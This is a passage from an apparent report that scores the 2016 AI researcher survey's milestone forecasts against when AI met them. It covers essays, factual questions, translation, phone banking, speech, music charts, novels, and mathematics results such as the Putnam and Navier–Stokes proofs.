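| Write a high-school history essay that would get high grades and pass plagiarism detectors | 2023 | Early 2023 | 0.96 | Met |
| Answer any "easily Googleable" factoid question better than an expert, from the internet | 2021 | Early 2023 | 1.34 | Met |
| Answer any "easily Googleable" open-ended factual question better than an expert, from the internet | 2026 | Early 2023 | 0.67 | Met |
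| Give good answers to factual questions with no definite correct answer | 2026 | November 2022 | 0.65 | Met |
| Translate most popular languages about as well as a fluent person unskilled at translation | 2023 | November 2025 | 1.35 | Met |
| Explain a machine's choice of moves to a layman, for any computer game it plays well | 2026 | November 2022 | 0.65 | Disputed |
| Write readable Python code for simple algorithms, given only a specification and examples | 2026 | August 2021 | 0.52 | Disputed |
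| Learn to sort lists much larger than any in training, without being given the form of the solution | 2021 | 2020 or November 2022 | 0.80 or 1.30 | Disputed |
| Provide phone banking as well as human operators, without annoying customers more | 2022 | – | At least 1.75 | Not met |
| Translate speech in a new language, given only unlimited films with subtitles | 2026 | – | At least 1.05 | Not met |
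| Translate a newly discovered language as well as a team of experts, from one bilingual document | 2036 | – | At least 0.53 | Not met |

Five of the eight milestones arrived within a few months of each other, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and Microsoft followed with its Bing chatbot. The researchers had put those five tasks between five and ten years away. All five came from a single advance in language models, so one forecast was late, one was about right and three were early.

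### The history essay

AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* gives the whaling industry's effect on the industrial revolution as an example essay topic. The essay only has to be one that "would receive high grades", so a teacher need not have marked it. Marks are still the best evidence, and the first ones were poor. Besides the two essays that a teacher gave 9 out of 20 or less, Levermore found a university essay on social policy that was assembled from selected ChatGPT paragraphs and passed with 53. The *Guardian* reported, without citing anyone, that academics thought ChatGPT's exam answers would earn an undergraduate full marks. Levermore reasoned that there would be more evidence if this were true.

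A newsletter post about the Bing chatbot, with a section headed "B- Essays No More", changed Levermore's mind. Levermore added that people generally overrate AI's essays and might be doing so here. The early-2023 date therefore rests on opinions of sample essays rather than a history teacher's grade. The exact date does not affect the ratio much. If the first essay worth a high grade had come at the end of 2023, the ratio would be 1.08.

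The condition about plagiarism detectors has become harder to interpret since 2016. Detectors then checked for passages copied from existing texts, which a newly composed essay contains few of. Many schools now also use software that estimates whether a machine wrote the text, and whether an essay passes can depend on the program. The 2016 respondents were very unlikely to have had such software in mind, so this report considers only copying.

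### Factual questions

Two of the three question tasks set a high standard. The machine must find answers on the internet and answer "any" easily Googleable question better than an expert on the topic who also has internet access. One task covers factoids, such as the number of lizard species in Great Britain, and the other covers open-ended questions, such as what it means if the lights dim when the microwave comes on.

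Alexander dated all three question tasks to 2022 and credited ChatGPT. But the tasks as worded require finding answers on the internet, and ChatGPT could not search the web when OpenAI released it. Crediting the Bing chatbot, which could search the web, moves the date to early 2023 and changes the factoid ratio only from 1.30 to 1.34.

The comparison with experts is a bigger problem. The chatbots of early 2023 sometimes invented facts, and a careful expert with a browser would have beaten them on some questions. If "any" means every question, no system is likely ever to pass. It more plausibly means questions on whatever topic the user chooses, so typical performance is what counts. Even then, the date depends more on the two graders' judgment than on a direct comparison between machines and experts, and it could be a year or more too early. A later date would make the factoid forecast look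 worse, since its median date was 2021. It would make little difference to the open-ended forecast, because that milestone would still count as early if it arrived before the middle of 2026.

The third task requires only "good answers" to questions such as whether the thylacine, an Australian marsupial, is extinct, or how safe it is to see a chiropractor. ChatGPT could discuss the evidence on such questions when it was released in November 2022, so that is a reasonable date for this milestone. The researchers' median prediction was 2026, the same as for the open-ended questions, although this task is much less demanding.

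### Explaining a machine's moves

The milestone requires explaining a machine's moves in any computer game that a machine plays well, "in a way that feels concise and complete to a layman". In the comments on Levermore's post, Alexander cited Meta's program for Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, and a partial game of chess against ChatGPT. ChatGPT explained all its moves until it began making impossible ones.

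Levermore then played Scrabble with ChatGPT, which explained its moves well. Levermore also asked ChatGPT to imagine watching Agent57, a program that plays Atari games, play *Montezuma's Revenge* for ten seconds. ChatGPT clearly summarized what the program was doing and why. After these trials, Levermore was "just about convinced".

In the Agent57 trial, however, ChatGPT was explaining moves that nobody had made. The milestone's wording requires only that an explanation "feels" complete, so a fluent invention can meet it. If the explanation must also give the real reasons for a move, the trials are weak evidence that the milestone has been met. ChatGPT had no access to Agent57's workings, and even a model that explains its own moves may cite reasons that had no part in choosing them. The milestone is therefore disputed. It was met early if an explanation only has to feel complete, but it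 is slightly overdue if the reasons must be real.

### Python code and sorting

The Python task requires a system to write "concise, efficient, human-readable" code when "given only" a specification of a sorted list and several examples of lists being sorted by quicksort. Codex, the coding model that OpenAI released in August 2021, could write such code. But its training data included many open-source programs, including versions of quicksort.

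Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts therefore thought Codex did not qualify. Levermore replied that "given" refers to what the system receives after training, since otherwise the question would have said "trained only on". The StarCraft milestone has a similar phrase, "given a video of the screen", which Levermore interpreted as limiting the machine's input during play, not its training data.

Other milestones support Levermore's reading, because the survey's writers stated limits on training when they wanted them. The Go task limits the number of training games, and one of the Atari tasks allows "only 20 minutes of training play time". On the other hand, examples of lists being sorted would help only a system that had to work out the algorithm for itself. Researchers were actively working on such systems in 2016, and the note on the sorting task mentions a type of neural network that had learned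 to sort from step-by-step records. Some respondents may well have pictured a machine discovering quicksort from examples, which is much harder than writing out a known algorithm.

If Codex counts, the milestone arrived in about half the time the researchers expected. Otherwise, it is overdue and may remain so for a long time, because running the test would require a laboratory to remove every sorting program from a model's training data. Laboratories have little reason to do that when existing models already write good code.

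The sorting task requires a machine to learn an efficient way of sorting numbers that still works on lists "much larger than in any training set used". Both graders counted this as met, Alexander citing ChatGPT and Levermore citing a 2020 sorting algorithm that uses machine learning. The algorithm's inventors tested it on up to a billion numbers, and on average it was 3.38 times as fast as the standard C++ sorting function. Stein-Perlman, who felt strongly that language models should not count, accepted Levermore's example.

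Speed is weak evidence for this milestone, though. In the 2020 algorithm, a model learns how the numbers are distributed and predicts roughly where each one belongs in the sorted list. Engineers designed the rest of the procedure, so the system arguably was "given the form of the solution", which the milestone's wording rules out. A language model that writes out a sorting program raises the same problem, because it has seen the solution in its training data. The median forecast of 2021 falls between the two systems, so whether it was early or late depends on which one a grader accepts.

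### Translation between popular languages

The standard for translation is a person who is fluent in both languages but "unskilled at translation". A system has to reach it for most kinds of text and in most popular languages, including difficult ones such as Czech, Chinese and Arabic.

Few tests compare AI with amateurs, and in 2023 the graders had little evidence. Alexander first counted the milestone as met after a few quick tests of ChatGPT. Levermore asked three friends, two of whom were fluent in two languages but unskilled at translation and one of whom had taken a university module in it. All three thought they were better than AI at translating web pages. Alexander came to agree with Levermore that the milestone had not been met, but he was less sure of this verdict than of any other.

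Much better evidence comes from WMT, an annual conference that runs a machine-translation competition. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) compared AI systems with professional translators on news, fiction, social media posts and transcribed speech. The organisers chose difficult documents where they had enough material. For most languages, annotators marked the errors in each translation and scored it out of 100.

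| English into | Professional translators | Highest-scoring AI system | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 80.8 | 88.7 |
| Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 (Algharb) | 84.0 | 83.8 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 77.0 (GPT-4.1) | 77.0 | 60.6 |

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system overall. It matched or beat the professionals in 10 of the 16 language pairs but did badly in Egyptian Arabic, perhaps because systems often produced standard Arabic instead of the dialect. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 stayed within four points of the professionals in all three languages the survey names. That probably meets the survey's standard, which is the performance of an amateur.

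The scores are imprecise, because one person did all the scoring for Czech and the 39 people who scored Chinese agreed only weakly with each other. Kocmi and colleagues caution that the professional translations were checked less than published or legal ones would be, and that the annotators' own preferences may have affected the results. But the milestone only requires matching an untrained bilingual, so comparing the systems with professionals leaves some room for error. The professionals' clear lead in Icelandic and Estonian does not count against the milestone, which covers only popular languages.

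The published result dates from November 2025, but AI may have reached amateur level well before then. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, looked at how the human translation ranked against AI systems in earlier WMT rounds where professionals had annotated the errors. The human translation came first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three in 2024 (English into German, English into Spanish, and Japanese into Chinese). So AI was beating professionals in some popular languages by 2024, and presumably matched amateurs sooner. If Alexander's quick tests of ChatGPT were right, the arrival ratio would be 0.93 instead of 1.35. The forecast was between almost exactly right and about two and a half years too early.

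The best systems still make mistakes that few bilingual people would. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,456 inputs in 109 languages that leading models struggle to translate. One is an English sentence about two new nurses who share the men's 100-metre world record. Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used a feminine Czech word for the nurses. Zouhar and colleagues suggest that a single serious error can lose a user's trust, which may be why the public still considers machine translation unreliable. However, they deliberately looked for failures and say their examples may not be typical. The milestone concerns "most types of text", so these errors do not change the verdict.

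### Languages that are new to the machine

Two of the tasks require a machine to learn a language it hasn't been taught. One is to translate speech "given only unlimited films with subtitles in the new language", though the machine may train on other languages in the usual way. The phrase is ambiguous. If the subtitles are in the new language, the machine has a transcript but no translation, and must work out the meaning from the pictures. If they are in a language it knows, they translate the speech for it, which makes the task much easier. The researchers' median prediction was 2026, and no public demonstration under either reading has come to light.

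The other task is to translate a text in a newly discovered language using "a single other document in both languages (like a Rosetta stone)". Every word of the text appears in that document, but the language is difficult, and the translation must be as good as a team of human experts could produce. The median date is 2036.

Newly discovered languages are rare, so the nearest tests use languages that models have barely seen. One is Kalamang, which is spoken on the Karas Islands in West Papua and is almost absent from the web. *Cartridges* (2025) describes a benchmark called Machine Translation from One Book, which gives a model a Kalamang grammar, a word list and some translated sentences. This is easier than the Rosetta stone task in one respect, because a linguist has already worked out the grammar. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (2024) includes a closer test,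 which gives the model the book's example sentences and translations but not its explanations. Even in that test, each sentence is paired with its translation, whereas the reader of a bilingual document may have to work out which parts correspond.

Another approach is to disguise a known language with a cipher that replaces each letter with another. This works as a test only if the model cannot undo the cipher and fall back on the language it knows. *Rashid* (2026) checked this by asking GPT-5.1 to guess the language, work out the cipher, recover the original text and translate it. The recovered text scored below 5 out of 100 on BLEU, which measures overlap with the correct text. This is close to random, and the score was no better when the model had guessed the language correctly. Any success at translating the disguised text should therefore come from learning it as a new language. But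 OpenAI has released much stronger models since GPT-5.1, and if they can break the cipher, the test no longer works.

Disguises of this kind matter because models often recognise languages from their training data. In *Typological Feature Induction as a Benchmark for Inductive Metalinguistic Reasoning* (2026), models answered questions about the structure of languages from sample sentences with translations. They did about as well with a handful of sentences as with more, and the translations added little. The models were probably using the samples to draw on what they had already learned about the language. They could not do this with a newly discovered language, so good results on existing languages, even obscure ones, are weak evidence that models can do the Rosetta stone task.

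Neither task has been met, but this is weak evidence about whether they are feasible, because few laboratories have a reason to try them. The forecast date for the Rosetta stone task is also still ten years away, and the researchers gave it only a 10% chance of being met by 2026.

### Phone banking

The phone banking milestone requires a machine to serve callers as well as a bank's human staff do, "without annoying customers more than humans". The machine also has to handle all sorts of occasional requests, for example for a replacement card or for help with part of the bank's website. The median predicted date was 2022. Levermore and Alexander both counted the milestone as not met in 2023.

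Whether banks use AI to answer their phones is a poor test of whether AI can do the job as well as human operators. A bank can install a system that is worse than its staff if it saves enough money, and callers may have no choice but to use it. A bank can also keep its human operators after machines have become good enough, because of regulation, worries about fraud or old computer systems.

Success rates from call centres can also mislead. If a bank sends simple requests to the machine and difficult ones to people, the machine will resolve a large share of its calls even if it is much worse than the people. A fair test would assign callers to a machine or a person at random and compare how many problems each solved, how annoyed customers were and how many had to call back. It would also have to cover unusual requests, since the milestone's wording includes them.

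No such public result has been found, so the verdict is "not met", with an arrival ratio of at least 1.75. The task may still be feasible in the survey's sense. Current models can hold a spoken conversation, look up a bank's rules and operate software, and a well-funded lab working with a bank could probably combine these skills within a year.

Whether the phone banking milestone was met affects how the forecasts are judged, because the two halves of the 2016 sample disagreed strongly about it. The researchers who gave dates were 90% sure that phone banking would be feasible by 2026, while those who gave probabilities put the chance at 40%. If a bank published a good comparison showing that its system had been ready by the summer of 2026, the first group's forecast would count as a success instead of a bad miss.

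## When did the image, speech, music and fiction milestones arrive?

Eight of the 2016 survey's milestones concern images, speech, songs and fiction. By 5 December 2026, AI had met three of them, three remained unmet and two were disputed. Each disputed milestone's date and ratio are again based on the interpretation that counts it as met.

| Task | 2016 median date | Date met | Arrival ratio | Verdict |
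|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group images of unseen objects into classes, after training on different classes | Late 2020 | 2021 | 1.11 | Met |
| Recognise an object in real scenes as well as a typical human, after seeing one labelled image | 2024 | – | At least 1.31 | Not met |
| Turn a short video of a scene into a realistic video from a substantially different angle | 2026 | 2021 | 0.50 | Met |
| Transcribe speech in varied accents and a noisy place as well as a typical human | 2026 | September 2022 | 0.63 | Met |
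| Read a passage aloud so that an expert listener can't tell the recording from a voice actor's | 2026 | May 2022 | 0.59 | Disputed |
| Compose a song good enough to reach the US Top 40, as a complete audio file | 2026 | August 2026 | 1.02 | Disputed |
| Produce a song indistinguishable from a new one by a particular artist | 2026 | – | At least 1.05 | Not met |
| Write a novel or short story good enough for the *New York Times* bestseller list | 2046 | – | At least 0.35 | Not met |

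### Images and video

In the grouping task, a machine trains on labelled photographs of some kinds of object and must then sort photographs of entirely different kinds of object into the right groups. The new groups should resemble those in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to test vision systems. The question includes no required accuracy or comparison with people.

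Alexander dated this milestone to 2021, and Levermore also counted it as met. The milestone has no accuracy threshold, so another grader could reasonably pick a date a year earlier or later, which would make the ratio 0.89 or 1.33. The forecast was therefore close, but whether it was early or late is unclear. The other half of the sample gave the task a 50% chance by 2026, so by that forecast it came about five years early.

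The recognition task is harder. AI Impacts gave the example of seeing one picture of a platypus and then recognising platypuses in nature photographs. According to a note under the question, deep networks often needed hundreds of examples to learn a new category. In 2023 Alexander counted the milestone as not met, and no known public comparison with people since then would change that verdict.

This milestone is hard to test partly because the object has to be new to the model. Current models have seen so many photographs from the web that recognizing a platypus would prove nothing, and a fair test would need objects absent from their training data. Face-recognition software has long been able to identify a stranger from one photograph, but only because its developers trained it on a vast number of other faces. General-purpose models can now take a reference picture and look for the same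 object in another image. A well-funded laboratory could quite possibly pass the test, so the ratio of at least 1.31 may reflect a lack of testing more than a lack of ability.

The video task is to turn a short clip into a 3D model good enough to show the scene from new viewpoints. The survey's example is recreating a filmed walk through a house along a very different path. Both graders counted the task as met, and Alexander again gave the date as 2021. In 2020, researchers introduced neural radiance fields, which made this kind of reconstruction far more realistic. The method trains a neural network to reproduce the original frames by learning the colour and density of each point in space, and a program can then draw the scene from a new position.

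The method can't recover anything the camera didn't record, such as the back of a sofa, so a very different path through a house is a hard test. A strict grader might want a later date than 2021, but the forecast would still have been too late if the milestone had arrived before mid-2026.

### Transcribing speech and reading aloud

Alexander dated the transcription milestone to 2022. The best candidate from that year is Whisper, a speech-recognition model that OpenAI released in September. OpenAI compared it with professional transcription services on 25 recordings, including broadcasts, telephone calls and meetings. Whisper's error rate was within a percentage point of those of the four services that used only human transcribers. A fifth service, which combined people with software, had an error rate 1.15 points lower than Whisper's.

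The milestone requires only the performance of "a typical human", who would presumably make more mistakes than a professional. But OpenAI did not choose those recordings for their noise, and people are good at following one voice in a crowded room. The evidence is therefore better for accents and ordinary recording conditions than for the "noisy environment" in the question. As with the video task, the milestone could have arrived later without missing the median prediction of 2026.

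The short labels that graders use for the reading-aloud milestone leave out most of its difficulty. In Alexander's table, the recording must be "indistinguishable from a human". The survey set a higher standard by requiring that an expert listener be unable to distinguish the recording from a voice actor's.

Microsoft's NaturalSpeech system came close to the easier standard in May 2022. Native speakers compared its output with real recordings of the same sentences, and the average ratings differed by only 0.01 points, a gap small enough to be due to chance. But the sentences were short, the listeners were not audio professionals, and the human voice was that of a volunteer audiobook reader.

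The milestone arrived in about 60% of the forecast time on a generous reading, which counts a careful native listener as an expert and accepts a short, neutral passage. A strict reading requires the machine to perform as an actor would, perhaps with dialogue and changes of mood, without a professional noticing that it is a machine. No public test of that kind has been found. Both graders counted the milestone as not met in 2023, but speech systems have improved a great deal since then, so the strict version may well be feasible too.

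### AI songs on the charts

The Top 40 task requires a song good enough to reach the Top 40, and the system "should output the complete song as an audio file". Several AI songs have done well on charts since 2025, but people did much of the work on some, and others succeeded only on minor charts.

| Song | Notable chart place | AI's part | Human part |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Walk My Walk" by Breaking Rust (2025) | No. 1, US Country Digital Song Sales | Lyrics, vocals and instruments | Prompts |
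| "Find Your Rest" by Solomon Ray (2025) | No. 11, US Digital Song Sales | Music and some of the lyrics | Some of the lyrics, mixing |
| "I Run" by Haven (2025) | No. 8, Australian singles | Turning a man's voice into a woman's | Writing, singing, production |
| "Like a Prayer" by Josh Fawaz (2026) | No. 2, Australian singles | Vocals and drums | The original Madonna song, other production |
| "Rubberz" by Fenix Flexin (2026) | No. 58 by 4 August, US Hot 100 | Probably most of the recording | Disputed |

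"Walk My Walk" is the clearest case of a song made by a machine, but its chart position is weak evidence. A song needs only about a thousand sales to appear on that chart, according to ArtistDirect's *Major Record Labels Push Global Chart Rules to Exclude Unlicensed AI Music* (2026). Few people now buy downloads, so a small group of enthusiasts can send a song to the top. IngaRose, an AI act, briefly led the US iTunes sales chart in April 2026, but this is weak evidence for the same reason.

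Other acts have appeared on charts that cover more than sales. Xania Monet, for example, reached No. 3 on Billboard's Hot Gospel Songs, according to Mixmag Asia. But Relix's *AI-Generated Song Tops Country Sales Chart* identifies her as the AI avatar of a human songwriter, Telisha Jones, so it is unclear how much her success shows about what a machine can compose.

"I Run" was far more popular, with more than 3.5 million US streams in four days in November 2025. One of its two British producers wrote and sang it, and they used the AI music generator Suno to change the voice. As a test of composition, it therefore fails the survey's second condition regardless of its chart position. The producers later released a version with a human singer, Kaitlin Aragon, which reached No. 9 in the UK but in the US only reached Billboard's list of songs just below the Hot 100. The song could evidently succeed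 without an AI voice, although publicity about the first version may have helped the second.

"Like a Prayer" has the same weakness, because Madonna's song was a hit decades earlier. But the cover does show that AI vocals need not put listeners off. It had spent 16 weeks in the Australian top 20 by late August 2026, according to Rock 102's *Australia’s music industry bans AI-generated tracks from official charts*, an Associated Press story. After Fawaz changed the credits to say that the vocals and beats were AI-generated, commercial radio stations kept playing it, and The Music reported that its airplay rose by 2% that week.

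### "Rubberz" and the Top 40

The strongest candidate for the Top 40 milestone is "Rubberz", a song by the rapper Fenix Flexin. It had climbed to No. 58 on the Hot 100, the main US singles chart, by 4 August 2026. Stereogum's *Fenix Flexin's "Rubberz" Seemingly Confirmed As AI-Generated By Treblo Exec* (2026) calls it the first AI-generated hit on that chart.

Flexin and his producer at first denied using AI. Another producer, Medasin, then showed how easily the music generator Treblo could reproduce the song's vocal style and some of its lyrical motifs. He also noticed that one early snippet's filename contained "Sonauto", Treblo's former name. When Flexin posted the separate vocal and instrument tracks as proof of human work, Medasin pointed out that software can extract such tracks from any finished recording.

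Treblo released a detector in early August, and Stereogum uploaded the song and got the result "Very likely Treblo". The company says the detector's false-positive rate is below 1 in 10,000. Treblo has an interest in being linked to a hit, but the filename and Medasin's demonstrations also suggest that the song was made with Treblo.

How much of the song a person made is less certain. Catlin (2026) reported in *So, Uh, One of the Songs of the Summer* that Flexin soon admitted to using AI but said it had nothing to do with the recording. Medasin says Flexin layered his own voice over Treblo's output to make it look authentic. If so, the machine produced a complete song and the human additions were mostly cosmetic. But if Flexin wrote the words and melody, the machine did much less than the milestone requires.

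Even if Medasin's account is right, the song reached only No. 58, outside the Top 40. But the milestone requires a song that is "good enough", and songs at No. 40 are probably not reliably better than the one at No. 58. Whether the milestone has been met is therefore disputed. It has been if a machine-made song that came fairly close to the Top 40 is good enough, but not if the song has to chart there or if Flexin did most of the composing.

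The dispute makes little difference to the forecast's accuracy. If a song met the milestone between August and December 2026, the ratio would be between 1.02 and 1.05, almost exactly on time. A grader would judge the median date to be far off only if they thought an earlier song was good enough or expected to wait several more years.

### Chart success as a test of ability

The survey question was about the quality of a song, but a chart place also depends on who releases the song, how they promote it and what the chart's owners allow. An unknown musician might have sold no copies of "Rubberz", but Flexin already had an audience as a member of the group Shoreline Mafia, and months of argument about whether the song was made with AI gave people another reason to listen.

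Fraud can also push a song up the charts. The three largest record companies say people often use fake streams to do this for AI tracks. The companies have a commercial interest in the issue, but the possibility of fraud makes a high chart position less convincing unless other evidence, such as radio play, supports it.

Chart rules can also keep a popular song out because of copyright concerns. "I Run" stood at No. 9 in the UK midweek update, according to Official Charts' *I RUN*, and chart-watchers reported that it then rose to No. 7, but it was missing from the final chart. The Music quotes a reported statement from the Official Charts Company that its policy excludes recordings "believed to potentially be infringing". Complex reported that Billboard withheld the song from the Hot 100 after "dozens" of takedown notices.

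New rules will make charts even less useful for grading this milestone. In July 2026, the international federation of record companies published guidelines under which a track must be "substantially human made" to qualify for official charts. Australia adopted a stricter rule at the end of August, requiring that humans wrote the song and performed the lead vocal and main instruments. The survey question was about a system that composes and records a whole song, but a song made that way could not enter the Australian chart, however popular it was.

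The rules are easier to apply to a recording than to the songwriting. Hypebot's *The AI Chart Rules Ask if a Record Is Human* (2026), an opinion piece from just before the Australian announcement, calls AI-assisted writing an unenforceable gap. A human band could play a song that a model composed, and nobody would need to know. Charts may therefore exclude songs that would count towards the milestone and admit machine-written songs that wouldn't count because people recorded them.

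Blind listening tests avoid these problems. In the best-known one, a 2025 survey for the streaming service Deezer, 9,000 people in eight countries heard two AI tracks and one human one. The widely reported result was that 97% couldn't tell AI music from human music. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if a single mistake counted as failure, as seems likely, people who guessed at random would fail 87.5% of the time. The respondents still did worse than that, which suggests that the AI tracks sounded convincingly human, but not that they were good enough for the Top 40.

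### Imitating a particular artist

The survey's example for this task is a song that "experienced listeners can't distinguish from a new song by Taylor Swift". In the closest public cases, AI imitates a voice but people write the song. "Heart on My Sleeve", released in April 2023, used AI to make its vocals resemble those of Drake and the Weeknd, but an anonymous songwriter wrote and produced it.

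"I Run" is better evidence that listeners can be fooled. So many people thought they heard the British singer Jorja Smith that she publicly denied taking part. The producers said they had not asked Suno to copy her, but one had promoted the song with her name as a hashtag, which would have suggested to listeners that she was the singer. People who hear a new voice on TikTok are also easier to fool than fans who know an artist's phrasing, lyrics and favourite chords.

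A proper test would mix machine-made songs with an artist's unreleased ones and ask experienced fans to sort them. No such test is known, so the milestone counts as not met. The lack of a test is weak evidence that current systems can't do the task. Grace and colleagues describe it as one of several "very economically valuable" tasks on their list, but a company that succeeded could hardly sell the songs, because streaming services remove songs that impersonate artists and the record labels would probably sue. A laboratory might therefore be able to do the task but have good reason not to demonstrate it.

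### A bestselling novel

The researchers expected AI to take thirty years to write a *New York Times* bestseller, three times as long as to produce a Top 40 song. No novel or short story on the list is publicly known to have been written by AI, so the milestone is classed as "not met".

This verdict is less certain than the one for songs because writers may hide their use of AI. Flexin denied using AI for months, and the rapper Tyga, who also kept quiet about it at first, compared disclosure to "a magician explaining how he does his tricks". Novelists have at least as much reason to keep quiet. A detector could find traces of AI in the sound of "Rubberz", but an author can retype and revise a model's prose until little evidence remains. A book's style can't prove that a model wrote it either, since people can write like machines. If a machine-written book has already made the list in secret,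 the milestone's ratio is at most 0.35 and the researchers were far too cautious.

The wording also sets a lower bar than Alexander's label, "Write a novel that becomes an NYT best-seller", suggests. A short story counts, and the work only has to be good enough to make the list. But the list ranks books, so even an excellent short story would rarely make it unless it was in a collection.

Fame distorts this test even more than it distorts the charts. Many readers buy a thriller because they know the author, so a model's mediocre novel might become a bestseller under a famous name, while a much better one by an unknown writer might sell a few hundred copies. A fairer test would give readers whole unsigned novels, some by a model and some by bestselling authors, and ask which they would buy or recommend. Excerpts would not be enough, because a model that can write a gripping page may still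 lose control of a plot over 400 pages.

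## How early did the mathematics and physics milestones arrive?

The researchers made their largest errors in mathematics. In 2016 they predicted, at the median, that AI would match the best entrants in the Putnam competition in 2051 and prove theorems fit for a top journal in 2066. AI reached the first milestone in December 2025 and, on one reading of the question, the second in October 2026. It has also solved a famous open problem, a task that AI Impacts added to the survey in 2023. The one physics task, working out the laws of a simulated world, had a median date of 2026 and has no public solution.

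| Task | Median date | Date met | Arrival ratio | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perform as well as the best human entrants in the Putnam competition | 2051 | December 2025 | 0.27 | Met |
| Routinely and autonomously prove theorems publishable in top journals, including generating the theorems | 2066 | October 2026 | 0.21 | Disputed |
| Solve a long-standing open problem from a list, without more human input (2023 survey) | 2050 | September 2026 | 0.11 | Met |
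| After time in a virtual world, output the differential equations that govern it | 2026 | – | At least 1.05 | Not met |

The 2050 date is a combined forecast, so a strictly comparable ratio would probably be somewhat higher than 0.11.

### The Putnam competition

The Putnam has twelve problems, six in each of two three-hour sessions. Entrants write out proofs, and each problem is worth 10 points.

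On 6 December 2025, the start-up Axiom ran its program AxiomProver on that day's problems. An official proctor passed them on after each session had begun, so the program could not have seen them in training. According to Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026), AxiomProver solved all twelve, eight before the exam ended and the other four over the following days.

AxiomProver writes its proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. This check is stricter about gaps in an argument than a human marker. It doesn't detect whether a problem was misstated in Lean, but Axiom has published its solutions, so others can look for such mistakes. Proofs in ordinary English were less reliable at the time. *Putnam-like dataset summary* (2025) compared language models on Putnam-style problems and found that some wrote complete, rigorous solutions while others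 produced only sketches, which earn few marks in the Putnam.

Very few people have solved all twelve problems, and wal.sh's *AxiomProver* repeats a press report that this was only the sixth perfect score in the contest's history. But human entrants have to finish on the day of the contest. Eight solutions are worth 80 of the 120 points, a very strong score but usually not a winning one. One of the eight also took 185 minutes, according to Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025*, five minutes longer than a session lasts.

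The milestone counts as "met" because its wording includes no time limit. Requiring one would mean a later arrival date, but even December 2026 would raise the ratio only from 0.27 to 0.30. Either date would be surprising given the 2016 forecasts, which put the chance of success within ten years below 10%.

### Theorems for a top journal

The theorem milestone has more conditions. A system must prove publishable theorems "routinely and autonomously", and it must also generate "the theorems to prove".

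AxiomProver solved four open problems in early 2026, but none were famous. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, dates the first somewhat famous result from a language model to May 2026, when OpenAI announced that its model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a set of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. One result is not enough to count as routine, but in October OpenAI released 706 significant results at once, an event mathematicians call "The Drop". Probably only some of them would suit a top journal, but a few dozen would be enough, so October is the better date for routine results.

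The last condition is harder to satisfy. People posed the best-known of these problems long before any machine solved them, and choosing a question worth asking is a large part of a mathematician's work. But a solver often has to discover which statement is true before proving it. The milestone is therefore disputed, since it has been met if a system may work on problems that people supply, but not if it must also think of the theorems itself.

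The forecast looks far too late on either reading. Even if machines took until 2036 to satisfy the strict reading, the ratio would be only 0.4.

### A famous open problem

In the task added in 2023, a machine receives a list of long-standing problems and must "solve one without more input from humans". The survey's main example is the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. VentureBeat reported that the combined forecast gave AI an even chance of solving such a problem within 27 years.

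It took less than three years. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. The proof shows that a fluid that starts at rest and is driven by a smooth force can develop a singularity, a point where the equations stop giving finite answers.

OpenAI's procedure was close to the survey's task. According to the company's account, quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), it ran an unreleased model on all the open Millennium problems and a few others. Copies of the model working in parallel as agents found the Navier–Stokes solution after about 88 hours, and checking it in Lean took another 17. *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (The Pioneer, 2026) reports that as many as 10,000 agents ran at once, at a cost of millions of dollars.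 OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said, "We didn't expect it to solve any."

It is less clear whether the agents worked without further human input. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) describes them as autonomous but also as working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. The rules would allow people to choose the problems and assign computing power, but not to suggest ideas for the proof. OpenAI's account describes only the permitted kind of help, so the milestone counts as met, but evidence that people suggested ideas for the proof would change that.

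There is also a dispute about where the ideas came from. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had spent almost a year on closely related problems, partly using OpenAI's coding tool Codex. OpenAI says that its researchers and agents saw none of this work before its release, but it cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's sessions helped to improve its models. This matters a great deal for credit but less for the milestone, because every model learns from human mathematics and the milestone restricts only the help a machine gets after receiving the list.

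The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is more famous but fits the milestone less well. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Alpöge announced a proof found with Anthropic's model Claude. According to Alpöge, as summarised in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he guided the search and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The survey's wording rules out this kind of collaboration. Using this proof instead of the Navier–Stokes one would leave the ratio at 0.11, because the two came ten weeks apart.

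People outside AI research also expected a longer wait. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had guessed that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Among 17 forecasters on Metaculus (2024), the median prediction for when an AI working independently would solve any Millennium problem was December 2035.

### How the forecasts moved

Researchers' expectations changed more for mathematics than for any other milestones between 2016 and 2022. The last column compares the average predicted wait until a milestone has a 50% chance of being reached in the 2022 and 2023 surveys, after removing extreme answers. All figures come from the fixed-probabilities format.

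| Task | 2016 median | 2022 median | Change in wait, 2022 to 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam competition | 2051 | 2027 | 2.9 years shorter |
| Publishable theorems | 2066 | 2037 | 0.1 years longer |
| Laws of a virtual world | 2026 | 2027 | 3.5 years longer |

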